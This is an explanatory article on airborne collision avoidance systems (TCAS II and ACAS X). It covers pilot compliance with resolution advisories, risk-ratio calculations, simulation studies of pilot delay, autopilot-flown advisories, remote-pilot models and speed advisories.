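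The most common reason, given for 45% of unfollowed RAs, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on that sighting or to avoid it visually. Another 15% ended before the pilot could respond, and 11% occurred close to the ground. The analysts judged that about 38% of the unfollowed RAs might have had a legitimate reason, such as terrain, a higher-priority warning, aircraft performance or a false alert, but they did not accept visual contact as a legitimate reason.

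SKYbrary lists incidents in which pilots went against an RA because they could see the other aircraft, or followed a controller's contradictory instruction. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending after a climb RA because they could see the other aircraft, a Thomas Cook 757. The Thomas Cook crew had obeyed their own descend RA and then had to reverse into a climb. In June of the same year, over Switzerland, the crew of a small business jet followed a controller's instruction to descend during a climb RA and passed 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally from an Airbus. The international rules had changed in response to Überlingen more than seven years earlier. Investigators found no explanation for the decision by the business jet's two pilots, who both held management positions at their company.

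Visual contact is a weaker explanation for unfollowed RAs at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see in time. In the survey, 46% of unfollowed RAs occurred below 3,000 ft, but pilots gave visual contact as the main reason at every altitude. In the European radar data, compliance with climb RAs was no better above 29,000 ft, where four out of 28 counted as followed under Method A.

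Training may account for some of the poor responses. Crews practise crossing RAs, which send them through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. The survey also suggests that pilots react better in flight if their instructors do not warn them in training that an RA is coming. RAs are too rare for crews to learn from experience alone. In the first edition of the European data, Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for about every 6,600 flight hours, or about one every eight years for a pilot flying 800 hours a year.

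### What this does to the risk ratio

A risk ratio calculated for perfect pilots can be corrected if one knows how pilots respond and where the danger lies. Divide the encounters into types, and let *wᵢ* be the share of NMACs without the system that occur in type *i*. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the probability that a pilot in such an encounter gives response *j*, and *Rᵢⱼ* the risk ratio for that response. Then

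> *R* = Σ *wᵢ pᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ*

where the sum runs over all encounter types and responses.

For a simple illustration, suppose that the ratio is 0.02 if the pilot follows the RA and 1 if not, and that 60% of pilots comply. If compliance has nothing to do with the danger, the result is

> *R* = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.41

The system then prevents 59% of NMACs instead of 98%.

Now divide the encounters into two equally numerous types. One carries 90% of the risk and sees 40% compliance, while the other carries 10% and sees 80%. The average is still 60%, but

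> *R* = 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2) = 0.57

If pilots instead complied 80% of the time in the dangerous encounters and 40% of the time in the others, *R* would be 0.26. The same average compliance can therefore leave about a quarter of the risk or more than half of it. Under these assumptions, only the compliance rate weighted by risk matters, and it would have to reach about 92% to bring *R* down to 0.1. None of the radar studies measured this weighted rate. Londner and Moss came closest, and their simulation suggests that the higher-risk case is more likely.

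The example assumes each encounter has one pilot who either responds or doesn't, and ignores the separation a second crew might provide. It also leaves out responses opposite to the advisory, for which *Rᵢⱼ* can exceed 1. Suppose an intruder is flying level, 300 ft above the ownship, and would pass safely. TCAS issues a descend advisory, but the ownship's pilot climbs at 1,500 ft/min after the standard delay. Fifteen seconds after the advisory, the aircraft are 89 ft apart vertically, in an NMAC that would not have happened if the pilot had stayed level.

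An opposite response can also do harm when the pilot would have made the same manoeuvre without TCAS. At Überlingen, the Tupolev was descending on the controller's instruction. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it.

This makes the dispute between Methods A and B important for the guarantee. Assign a risk ratio of 0.02 to followed and excessive responses, 0.5 to weak ones, 1 to absent ones and 2 to opposite ones. Only the first figure resembles a published estimate and the others are hypothetical. Method A does not separate absent responses from weak ones, so both count as 0.5 there. With compliance independent of danger, the European data give:

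| RAs | *R*, Method A | *R*, Method B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Climb and descend only | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The two methods' results differ by a factor of almost three across all RAs, but barely differ for climb and descend RAs. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from how to score pilots who are slow to level off, and judging by their flight paths, most of those pilots were probably in little danger. For climb and descend RAs, which require the largest changes of course, about half of the original risk would remain under either method.

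### Simulating variable pilots in TCAS II and ACAS Xa

Studies used to approve these systems have mostly run large sets of encounters with little variation in how the pilot responds. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, argues that they should include much more variation. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre where he works, developed the CAVEAT simulator with EUROCONTROL and the company Everis. CAVEAT can run TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, according to SKYbrary's *CAVEAT tool* (2025).

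Van Beek's (2021) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, used CAVEAT to compare the two systems. Van Beek constructed encounters between two aircraft with the same system, varying their altitude, course, speed and vertical rate. She simulated each encounter once with fixed settings and 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. With the random settings, the aircraft passed closer together on average, and the probability of an NMAC changed significantly.

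Van Beek then worsened the settings one at a time, for example by halving the probability that the pilot responds or doubling the delay. Three settings had the most effect in both systems: the probability that the pilot responds to the first RA, the pilot's average delay before acting, and the error in measured altitude.

ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs than TCAS II but was more sensitive to these settings. Doubling one of the three roughly doubled its NMAC probability. One would expect such a near-proportional increase if most of the NMACs left in ACAS Xa come from late or absent responses, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou found in their model of an early version. With TCAS II, the probability usually rose by a smaller proportion, but ACAS Xa can still be safer with poor pilots. In a hypothetical case where slower pilots raised the NMAC probability from 2% to 4% with ACAS Xa and from 6%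 to 9% with TCAS II, ACAS Xa would be more sensitive and still have fewer NMACs.

The NMAC probability rose when van Beek worsened the delay settings separately, but fell when she worsened them all together. The drop remains unexplained, and she recommends further analysis. Until it is explained, the simulations are better evidence that pilot delay matters than of how much it matters. Van Beek also designed the simulated encounters herself, so the probabilities don't translate into a risk ratio for real traffic.

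### The standard response as a training target

The standard response can be defended as a target for pilots rather than a description of the average pilot. IATA and EUROCONTROL present the five-second delay and quarter-g acceleration in a section on what pilots must do, and they advise airlines to check flight data against their performance limits and retrain crews where necessary. On this view, a compliance rate of 31% shows a failure of training or discipline, and lowering the standard to match would make matters worse by requiring earlier alerts, which would mean more unnecessary ones.

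A fixed pilot model also makes comparisons fair. If engineers simulate TCAS II version 7.1 and an ACAS X prototype with the same pilot model, any difference in the results comes from the software.

The defence works for training but not for the safety claim. TCAS II uses the standard response as a prediction every time it chooses an advisory. A risk ratio calculated with that response is also a prediction of how many NMACs will happen, and it will be too low if a large share of crews respond differently. Even a comparison between systems is fair only for the pilot response it assumes, since Van Beek's results show that one system's advantage over the other can change with the pilot's delay and probability of response.

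Regulators could keep the five-second target for training while asking for risk ratios calculated with measured responses. Londner and Moss show how to do this for climb and descend RAs, although their test for what counts as a response would need to be stricter. Training could narrow the gap between the two figures, but pilots had already been flying with TCAS II for about three decades when EUROCONTROL published its results. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme, acknowledges that pilots often do not respond in the way TCAS II was designed for and proposes having the autopilot fly the RA instead.

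## Automatic and remote responses (2009 to 2026)

Airbus developed an autopilot mode called AP/FD TCAS that flies the RA, and SESAR later proposed extending the idea to other aircraft. The mode keeps the autopilot on, whereas IATA tells crews to disengage it. AP/FD stands for the autopilot and the flight director, the crossed bars on the pilot's display that show how to steer.

### The Airbus autopilot mode

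If the autopilot is engaged when an RA appears, it flies the manoeuvre itself, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. If the autopilot is off, the pilot follows the flight director bars, according to Botargues's *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode*. The bars switch to RA guidance, or reappear automatically if the flight director was also off, and the pilot centres them to bring the vertical speed out of the red zone of the display and into the green. A pilot flying by hand therefore no longer has to judge how far to pull, but still has to decide to respond and do it in time.

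On most aircraft, a crew that does nothing fails to comply with the advisory, but with this mode and the autopilot on, the aircraft follows it without crew action. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot at any moment and fly by hand.

All A350s and A380s have the mode, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. According to SKYbrary, 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had it in September 2021.

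### Preventing the alert

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) describes a second function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), intended to reduce the number of RAs in busy airspace. It deals with aircraft that level off at the normal separation of 1,000 ft above or below other traffic. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an estimate that two such encounter types produce more than half of all RAs in Europe. In 2003, after an incident, France's accident investigators had recommended that Airbus take the RA thresholds into account when its autopilot levels off.

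SKYbrary's *TCAS alert prevention (TCAP)* (2022) explains that TCAP reduces an aircraft's vertical rate towards its selected altitude after a traffic alert, provided the autopilot or flight director is on. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,400 ft/min, 1,200 ft below another in level flight. TCAS projects that they will be at the same altitude in 30 seconds. If the climb slows to 1,200 ft/min, the projected time rises to 60 seconds, and an RA becomes much less likely.

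Fewer unnecessary RAs may make crews more willing to follow the rest, as Lee and Wolpert's model of pilots suggests. But the function may lower the measured compliance rate, because it removes level-off RAs, which crews follow more often than climbs and descents. If it had removed half of the level-off RAs from EUROCONTROL's sample at random, the share of RAs followed, as measured by Method B, would have dropped from 55% to about 50% with no change in how crews responded.

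### The SESAR validation

In 2011, the SESAR Joint Undertaking tested what would happen if every aircraft type with TCAS II could respond automatically. It simulated encounters from a statistical model of European traffic, including altimeter errors, and replaced half or all of the pilots' manual responses with automatic ones. The simulated autopilot waited 3, 4, 5 or 7 seconds, accelerated at 0.15 to 0.30 g and aimed for 200 ft/min more than the advised rate.

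In the reference case, all pilots fly by hand. One in five ignores every RA (30% of pilots below 5,000 ft and 10% above), and the rest fly the standard response, which gives a risk ratio of 0.323. The overall share who ignore RAs is close to the 23% of crews in the European recordings who had not responded eight seconds after a climb or descend RA.

SESAR then made two opposite assumptions about the pilots who ignore RAs. Under partial compliance, they also prevent the autopilot from responding. Under full compliance, they let it fly. With an acceleration of 0.25 g, the risk ratios are:

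| Autopilot delay | Half equipped, partial compliance | All equipped, partial compliance | Half equipped, full compliance | All equipped, full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 0.351 | 0.386 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| 5 s | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.226 | 0.155 |
| 4 s | 0.315 | 0.309 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| 3 s | 0.311 | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.116 |

With a delay of 4 seconds or less, the ratio is below the reference in every column and at the other accelerations SESAR tested. SESAR therefore recommended a delay of no more than 4 seconds. However, the margin is small under partial compliance. With a delay of 3 seconds and a gentle acceleration of 0.15 g, the ratio falls only from 0.323 to 0.320.

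Almost all of the benefit comes from responding to RAs that crews would otherwise have ignored. With every aircraft equipped and a 4-second delay, the ratio falls by 0.198. Supplying the missing responses accounts for 0.184 of this, and the faster, more precise manoeuvre for the other 0.014. Even an autopilot that always takes 7 seconds gives a lower ratio (0.229) than standard pilots do when a fifth of them never respond.

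SESAR also ran a reference case with pilots whose delays and accelerations varied as in recorded flights, which raised the ratio only from 0.323 to 0.332. In these simulations, slow and weak responses therefore mattered far less than no response.

An autopilot with a 5-second delay can do worse than a standard pilot with the same initial delay, because the simulated autopilot takes 5 seconds to respond to every RA, including reversals, while the standard pilot responds to later RAs in about half that time. SESAR found far fewer reversals and strengthened RAs when delays were shorter, so the system relied less often on a second response.

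Following more RAs can disrupt controllers' plans. In one encounter, the crew of one aircraft ignored its RAs, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude as the controller had planned, 1,000 ft apart. When the autopilot followed the RAs, the aircraft did not cross in altitude and passed 850 ft apart, still safe but in the opposite vertical order from the one the controller expected.

### Alerting later because the response is faster

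If the response is reliably faster, the computer can wait longer before alerting. SESAR tested a version of TCAS II that issues its first RA 3 seconds later, with an autopilot that responds in 2 seconds. With every aircraft equipped and complying, the risk ratio was about 60% below the reference, nearly as low as with the 4-second autopilot and the usual thresholds. Alerting later also led to 7% fewer aircraft with RAs, 13% fewer with RAs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude, and 41% fewer with complicated sequences of RAs.

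The later alert can reduce separation. In one encounter, the usual thresholds produced a descend RA and 1,200 ft of separation. When the alert came three seconds later, the aircraft were closer in altitude, and the computer issued a climb through the intruder's altitude instead. The intruder then began to climb, and the two aircraft passed 50 ft apart. SESAR considered this geometry rare.

The change also makes the system depend more on the autopilot being engaged. In the level encounter from the earlier sections, suppose the RA comes with 12 seconds left instead of 15. An autopilot that responds in 2 seconds and climbs at 1,500 ft/min gains 211 ft, the same as the standard pilot gains from the 15-second alert. If the autopilot is off and the pilot takes 7 seconds to respond, the gain is 86 ft and an NMAC occurs. With the usual thresholds, the same pilot would have gained 161 ft.

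### What a guarantee must now assume

The theorems of Jeannin and colleagues are much easier to apply when an autopilot is engaged, because its delay has a known limit and the calculation need not allow for free acceleration if the autopilot holds level until it begins the manoeuvre. In the level encounter, a 4-second delay without free acceleration requires 9.6 seconds of warning, compared with 44.7 seconds for a 5-second delay with half a g of free acceleration.

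But the theorem now holds only while the autopilot is engaged. Pilots often fly by hand at low altitude, where many of the unfollowed RAs in EUROCONTROL's survey occurred. The flight director still helps them, but their response delay must again be accounted for.

A crew can also disconnect the autopilot because they can see the other aircraft, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an RA. SESAR's two compliance cases give the upper and lower limits of this effect. If half of the crews who now ignore RAs left the autopilot engaged, the risk ratio with a 4-second delay would be about 0.22, assuming the ratio changes linearly with that share. These simulations do not show what share is realistic, but it affects the risk ratio more than the choice between a 3-second and a 4-second delay.

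Aircraft performance matters more when no pilot is there to judge whether a climb is possible. TCAS II can suppress climb RAs that an aircraft cannot fly in full, but SESAR found that a weak climb was better than no climb RA. In one encounter at 37,000 ft, an intruder climbed from below and its crew ignored its RAs. Separation was 600 ft with a full climb, 500 ft with a climb limited to 1,000 ft/min, and zero when the computer could not issue a climb RA. SESAR tested only a few hand-picked encounters, but another in which a crew ignored its RAs showed the same pattern.

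The autopilot also cannot detect a false alert. If an intruder's transponder reports the wrong altitude, a pilot may see that the RA makes no sense and decline it, but the autopilot will follow it unless the crew intervenes. Making it easier for the crew to intervene protects against this error, but also makes it easier for them to reject a correct RA.

The autopilot controls only its own aircraft. With a 4-second delay and full compliance, the ratio is 0.220 if half the fleet has the function and 0.125 if the whole fleet has it. At Überlingen, automating the Boeing's response would not have stopped the Tupolev's crew from descending too.

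The SESAR Joint Undertaking later wrote safety and performance requirements for extending the Airbus solution to other aircraft, in *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*.

### The response that the standards assume

The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft responds from a control station on the ground. ACAS Xu first gives this remote pilot guidance to remain well clear, which starts a few minutes before the aircraft would meet and shows which headings and vertical rates to avoid. If that fails, it issues RAs, which can require a turn, a climb or descent, or both.

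EUROCAE, a European standards body, published the standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020 and a revised standard for ACAS Xa in June 2023. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, summarise the responses that each assumes:

| System | First RA | Later RA | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II and ACAS Xa, in validation studies | 5 s | 2.5 s | 0.25 g, then 0.35 g |
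| ACAS Xu | 5 s | 2.5 s, if in the same dimension | 0.25 or 0.33 g, or a turn of 3° per second |

The remote pilot's response is thus almost the same as that of a pilot on board. The ACAS Xu standard also permits an autopilot to fly the RA, and the remote pilot may override it.

The link to the aircraft can add up to 2.5 seconds under American standards, which allow 1 second for data to reach the ground, half a second to display it and 1 second to send the pilot's command back. Many uncrewed aircraft also climb slowly, so a first RA from ACAS Xu may be for only 1,000 ft/min. In the level encounter with 15 seconds of warning, a pilot who responds after five seconds gains about 149 ft at that rate. With the full link delay, the gain falls to 108 ft, and less than half a second of further delay would cause an NMAC.

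In simulator trials that Stroeve and colleagues cite, remote pilots took 2.8 seconds on average to respond to RAs, with times ranging from under 1 second to more than 10. They complied with 94% of vertical RAs, a far higher rate than that of crews in the radar studies. These pilots had no view of the traffic and knew they were taking part in a trial. Compliance with turn RAs also started at 94% but fell below 50% from the fourth update onwards because the instructions changed so often.

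### A model of the remote pilot

Stroeve and colleagues built a detailed model of the remote pilot for the CAVEAT simulator. The model separates several factors that a single response delay would combine.

The simulated pilot perceives the aircraft's state, the flight plan and the output of ACAS Xu. The pilot has to interpret guidance, but not RAs. For example, if the display shows that vertical rates between −600 and 100 ft/min should be avoided and the aircraft is descending at 200 ft/min, the nearest permitted rate is a climb of 100 ft/min. A pilot who prefers to continue in the same direction may instead descend at 600 ft/min, unless that exceeds the limit the pilot has set.

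The model then sets separate response modes for guidance and RAs. The pilot may ignore the system, respond only by turning, respond only by climbing or descending, or do both. Each mode stays the same throughout an encounter, so the model can represent a pilot who has decided not to respond.

The delay in responding to a first instruction is the preparation time plus the action time, while the delay for a later instruction is only the action time. When delays are random, the simulator draws the action time once per encounter, so a slow pilot stays slow throughout the encounter, unlike in the MDP behind ACAS X.

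Coordination with air traffic control may add another delay to guidance, but not to resolution advisories (RAs), which need no approval. The model also sets the acceleration or turn rate and adds communication delays. It has 26 adjustable parameters, or 40 when all its random components are switched on. Stroeve and colleagues argue that every validation report should state the parameter values, since results from different simulated pilots are not comparable.

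### When a faster pilot does worse

Stroeve and colleagues simulated 72 encounters between pairs of uncrewed aircraft to see how much the pilot model matters. Both aircraft had ACAS Xu, and each pair would have collided without avoidance. The total delay for most instructions was 4.5 seconds, or 14.5 seconds if the pilot first talked to a controller.

The main measure was loss of well clear, which occurs when two aircraft are within 450 ft vertically, are on course to pass within 4,000 ft horizontally, and have roughly 35 seconds or less until they meet. The well-clear buffer is much larger than the NMAC volume.

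| What the pilots follow, turning and climbing or descending | Delay | Loss of well clear, perfect sensors | Loss of well clear, sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 4.5 s | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Guidance only | 14.5 s | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Guidance and RAs | 14.5 s for guidance | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| RAs only | Short | 75.0% | 69.4% |

Pilots who ignored the guidance and waited for a resolution advisory (RA) lost the buffer in most encounters, but had no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when they manoeuvred both horizontally and vertically. With perfect sensors, NMACs occurred whenever pilots who had only the guidance responded after a long delay. Adding RAs prevented all of these NMACs, so RAs compensated for slow pilot responses in this test.

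Shorter delays were not always better. In one simulated encounter, an aircraft climbing at 800 ft/min met another descending at the same rate on a course that differed by 45°. With the long delay, the two passed safely after some weaving. With the short delay, each repeatedly turned away, turned back towards its route as soon as the guidance allowed, and triggered new guidance. They still had not passed each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have met. The pair flew 53,400 ft of extra horizontal distance, compared with 16,800 ft with the long delay.

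Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which both sides keep changing what they do without finishing their task. It resembles the loop of reversals that Julian and Kochenderfer found in neural-network advisories, but a pilot who responds promptly can also cause it. Small sensor errors ended the livelock in seven of ten further runs, probably because they disturbed the symmetry between the aircraft.

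The simulated pilots don't know the right-of-way rules and no controller intervenes, so real pilots and controllers would probably stop such an encounter sooner. Stroeve and colleagues conclude that an autopilot strictly following the guidance could get into the same livelock. SESAR's case for automation therefore applies to RAs, which are brief and coordinated between equipped aircraft, but not to guidance, which is neither brief nor coordinated.

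### Planning around the delay

One cause of the livelock is that ACAS Xu has no information about where either aircraft is meant to go. Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues tested an alternative that uses this information in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of future actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Here, each plan covers the next 120 seconds of turns. The controller is designed to keep the aircraft near its route, avoid sudden changes in turn rate and stay 1.8 nautical miles from the other aircraft.

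A full plan also makes it possible to compensate for a known delay. Let *u*(*k* | *s*) be the turn rate that the plan made at time *s* sets for *k* seconds later. With a delay of δ, an ordinary controller and the new one produce these turn rates at time *t*:

> ordinary: *u*(0 | *t* − δ)
>
> delay-aware: *u*(δ | *t* − δ)

Suppose the current plan is to turn right for 10 seconds and then fly straight, and the pilot takes 12 seconds to respond. The ordinary controller displays "turn right", and the aircraft turns 12 seconds later, when the plan required it to fly straight. The delay-aware controller displays the instruction planned for 12 seconds later, "fly straight", so the pilot follows it at the right time. The instruction to turn would have come from an earlier plan. In the simulations, the delay-aware controller reduced the weaving caused by the delay.

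The comparison with ACAS Xu covers eight encounters at a single altitude, with four angles between the courses and two speeds for one of the aircraft. Fixed delays represent an autopilot (1 second), a quick pilot (4 seconds) and a slow pilot who may consult a controller (12 seconds). Random delays have a mean of 4 seconds and exceed 12 seconds about 1.4% of the time. With sensor errors, the aircraft lost well clear in these shares of runs:

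| Delay | ACAS Xu, one aircraft equipped | MPC, one equipped | ACAS Xu, both equipped | MPC, both equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27.0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 4 s | 29.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 12 s | 50.6% | 12.5% | 38.0% | 0% |
| Random | 31.3% | 0% | 16.5% | 0% |

ACAS Xu does only slightly better when an autopilot responds after 1 second than when a pilot responds after 4 seconds, but it does much worse when the pilot takes 12 seconds. MPC keeps the aircraft apart more reliably and adds much less distance to the flight. Over all runs with sensor errors or random delays, MPC added about 2.2 km on average, compared with 8.5 km for ACAS Xu.

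The evidence on NMACs is weaker. Without randomness, ACAS Xu had one NMAC in 48 encounters, with slow pilots in both aircraft, and MPC had none. With randomness, the rates were 0.15% and zero. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues ran each random case ten times, which would make about 800 MPC runs if they repeated every encounter. At ACAS Xu's rate, that many runs would contain about one NMAC, so finding none could easily be luck. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also listed an NMAC rate of 29.25% for one ACAS Xu case, which is zero in the later version.

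The two systems were not tested under equal conditions either. MPC received both aircraft's planned routes, which ACAS Xu doesn't use, and assumed that each aircraft broadcast them truthfully. MPC's target separation of 1.8 nautical miles is nearly three times the 4,000 ft in the definition of well clear. The simulated ACAS Xu pilot always turned to the nearest permitted heading and back again, which encourages livelock. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement comes from handling the delay and how much from knowing the routes.

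To compensate for a delay, the controller also needs a value for it. For random delays it used the average, and Bahari Kordabad and colleagues report that it worked less well when the actual delay differed from the average. The plan is allowed to fall short of the 1.8-mile separation, with a penalty, so the method doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Jeannin and colleagues proved.

### Pilots who follow only some of the instructions

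ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis, was still in development in 2022. These aircraft may have to follow narrow fixed routes, so manufacturers and operators suggested a third type of advisory, to speed up or slow down without leaving the route. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with an optimised table like those of ACAS X.

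Speed advisories worked badly on their own. They change the aircraft's speed at only 0.0625 g, so they must be issued early, and slowing down in a head-on encounter only postpones the collision. In encounters between cruising aircraft, the risk ratio was 6 to 69 times higher with speed advisories alone than with turns or with climbs and descents. When the system combined speed advisories with the other advisories and the pilot followed them all, the risk fell slightly but alerts increased a lot.

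A pilot may not follow them all, however. Katz and colleagues assume that the pilot decides independently whether to follow each type of instruction, with the same probability *p*. If *q* is the probability that the pilot follows none of *N* simultaneous instructions, then

> *p* = 1 − *q*^(1/*N*)

They set *q* at 10%, whether the system gives two instructions or three. With a turn and a vertical instruction, the pilot follows each with probability 68%. With a speed instruction added, this falls to 54%. The NMAC probabilities for each response are:

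| Pilot follows | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Probability with two instructions | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 301 | 10% | 10% |
| Speed only | 132 | – | 12% |
| Turn only | 8.1 | 22% | 12% |
| Vertical only | 2.1 | 22% | 12% |
| Turn and vertical | 1.7 | 46% | 13% |
| Speed and one other | 1.5 to 4.3 | – | 27% |
| All three | 1.4 | – | 15% |

Overall, the speed instruction raises the rate from 33.1 to 47.7 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, an increase of 44%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 12% of pilots who change speed and do nothing else. A simple compliance count might include these pilots because they responded, even though they chose the instruction that helps least.

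The effect depends on how often pilots ignore everything. Only the 10% case below is a published total, and the others follow from the same formula and NMAC probabilities:

| Probability of no response | Two instructions | Three instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 | 1.4 | −16% |
| 1% | 5.3 | 9.9 | +86% |
| 10% | 33.1 | 47.7 | +44% |
| 30% | 93 | 112 | +20% |

The number of additional NMACs grows as more pilots ignore all instructions, but the percentage increase shrinks because NMACs involving those pilots come to make up most of the total. In this model, the speed instruction already does more harm than good when one pilot in 10,000 ignores all instructions.

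That conclusion assumes that *q* stays fixed, so the pilot follows each of the original instructions less often when a new one is added. If the pilot followed all three with the earlier probability of 68%, the same figures would give about 20.8 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, a decrease of 37%. Whether a third instruction helps therefore depends on whether it reduces compliance with the other two. Some of the remote pilots stopped following turn RAs after several updates, which suggests that extra instructions can reduce compliance, but those were repeated updates and not a new type of advisory.

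Katz and colleagues conclude that speed advisories could improve safety when the aircraft responds automatically, because an autopilot can carry out several instructions at once. They think the benefit may not justify the extra alerts when a human pilot responds.
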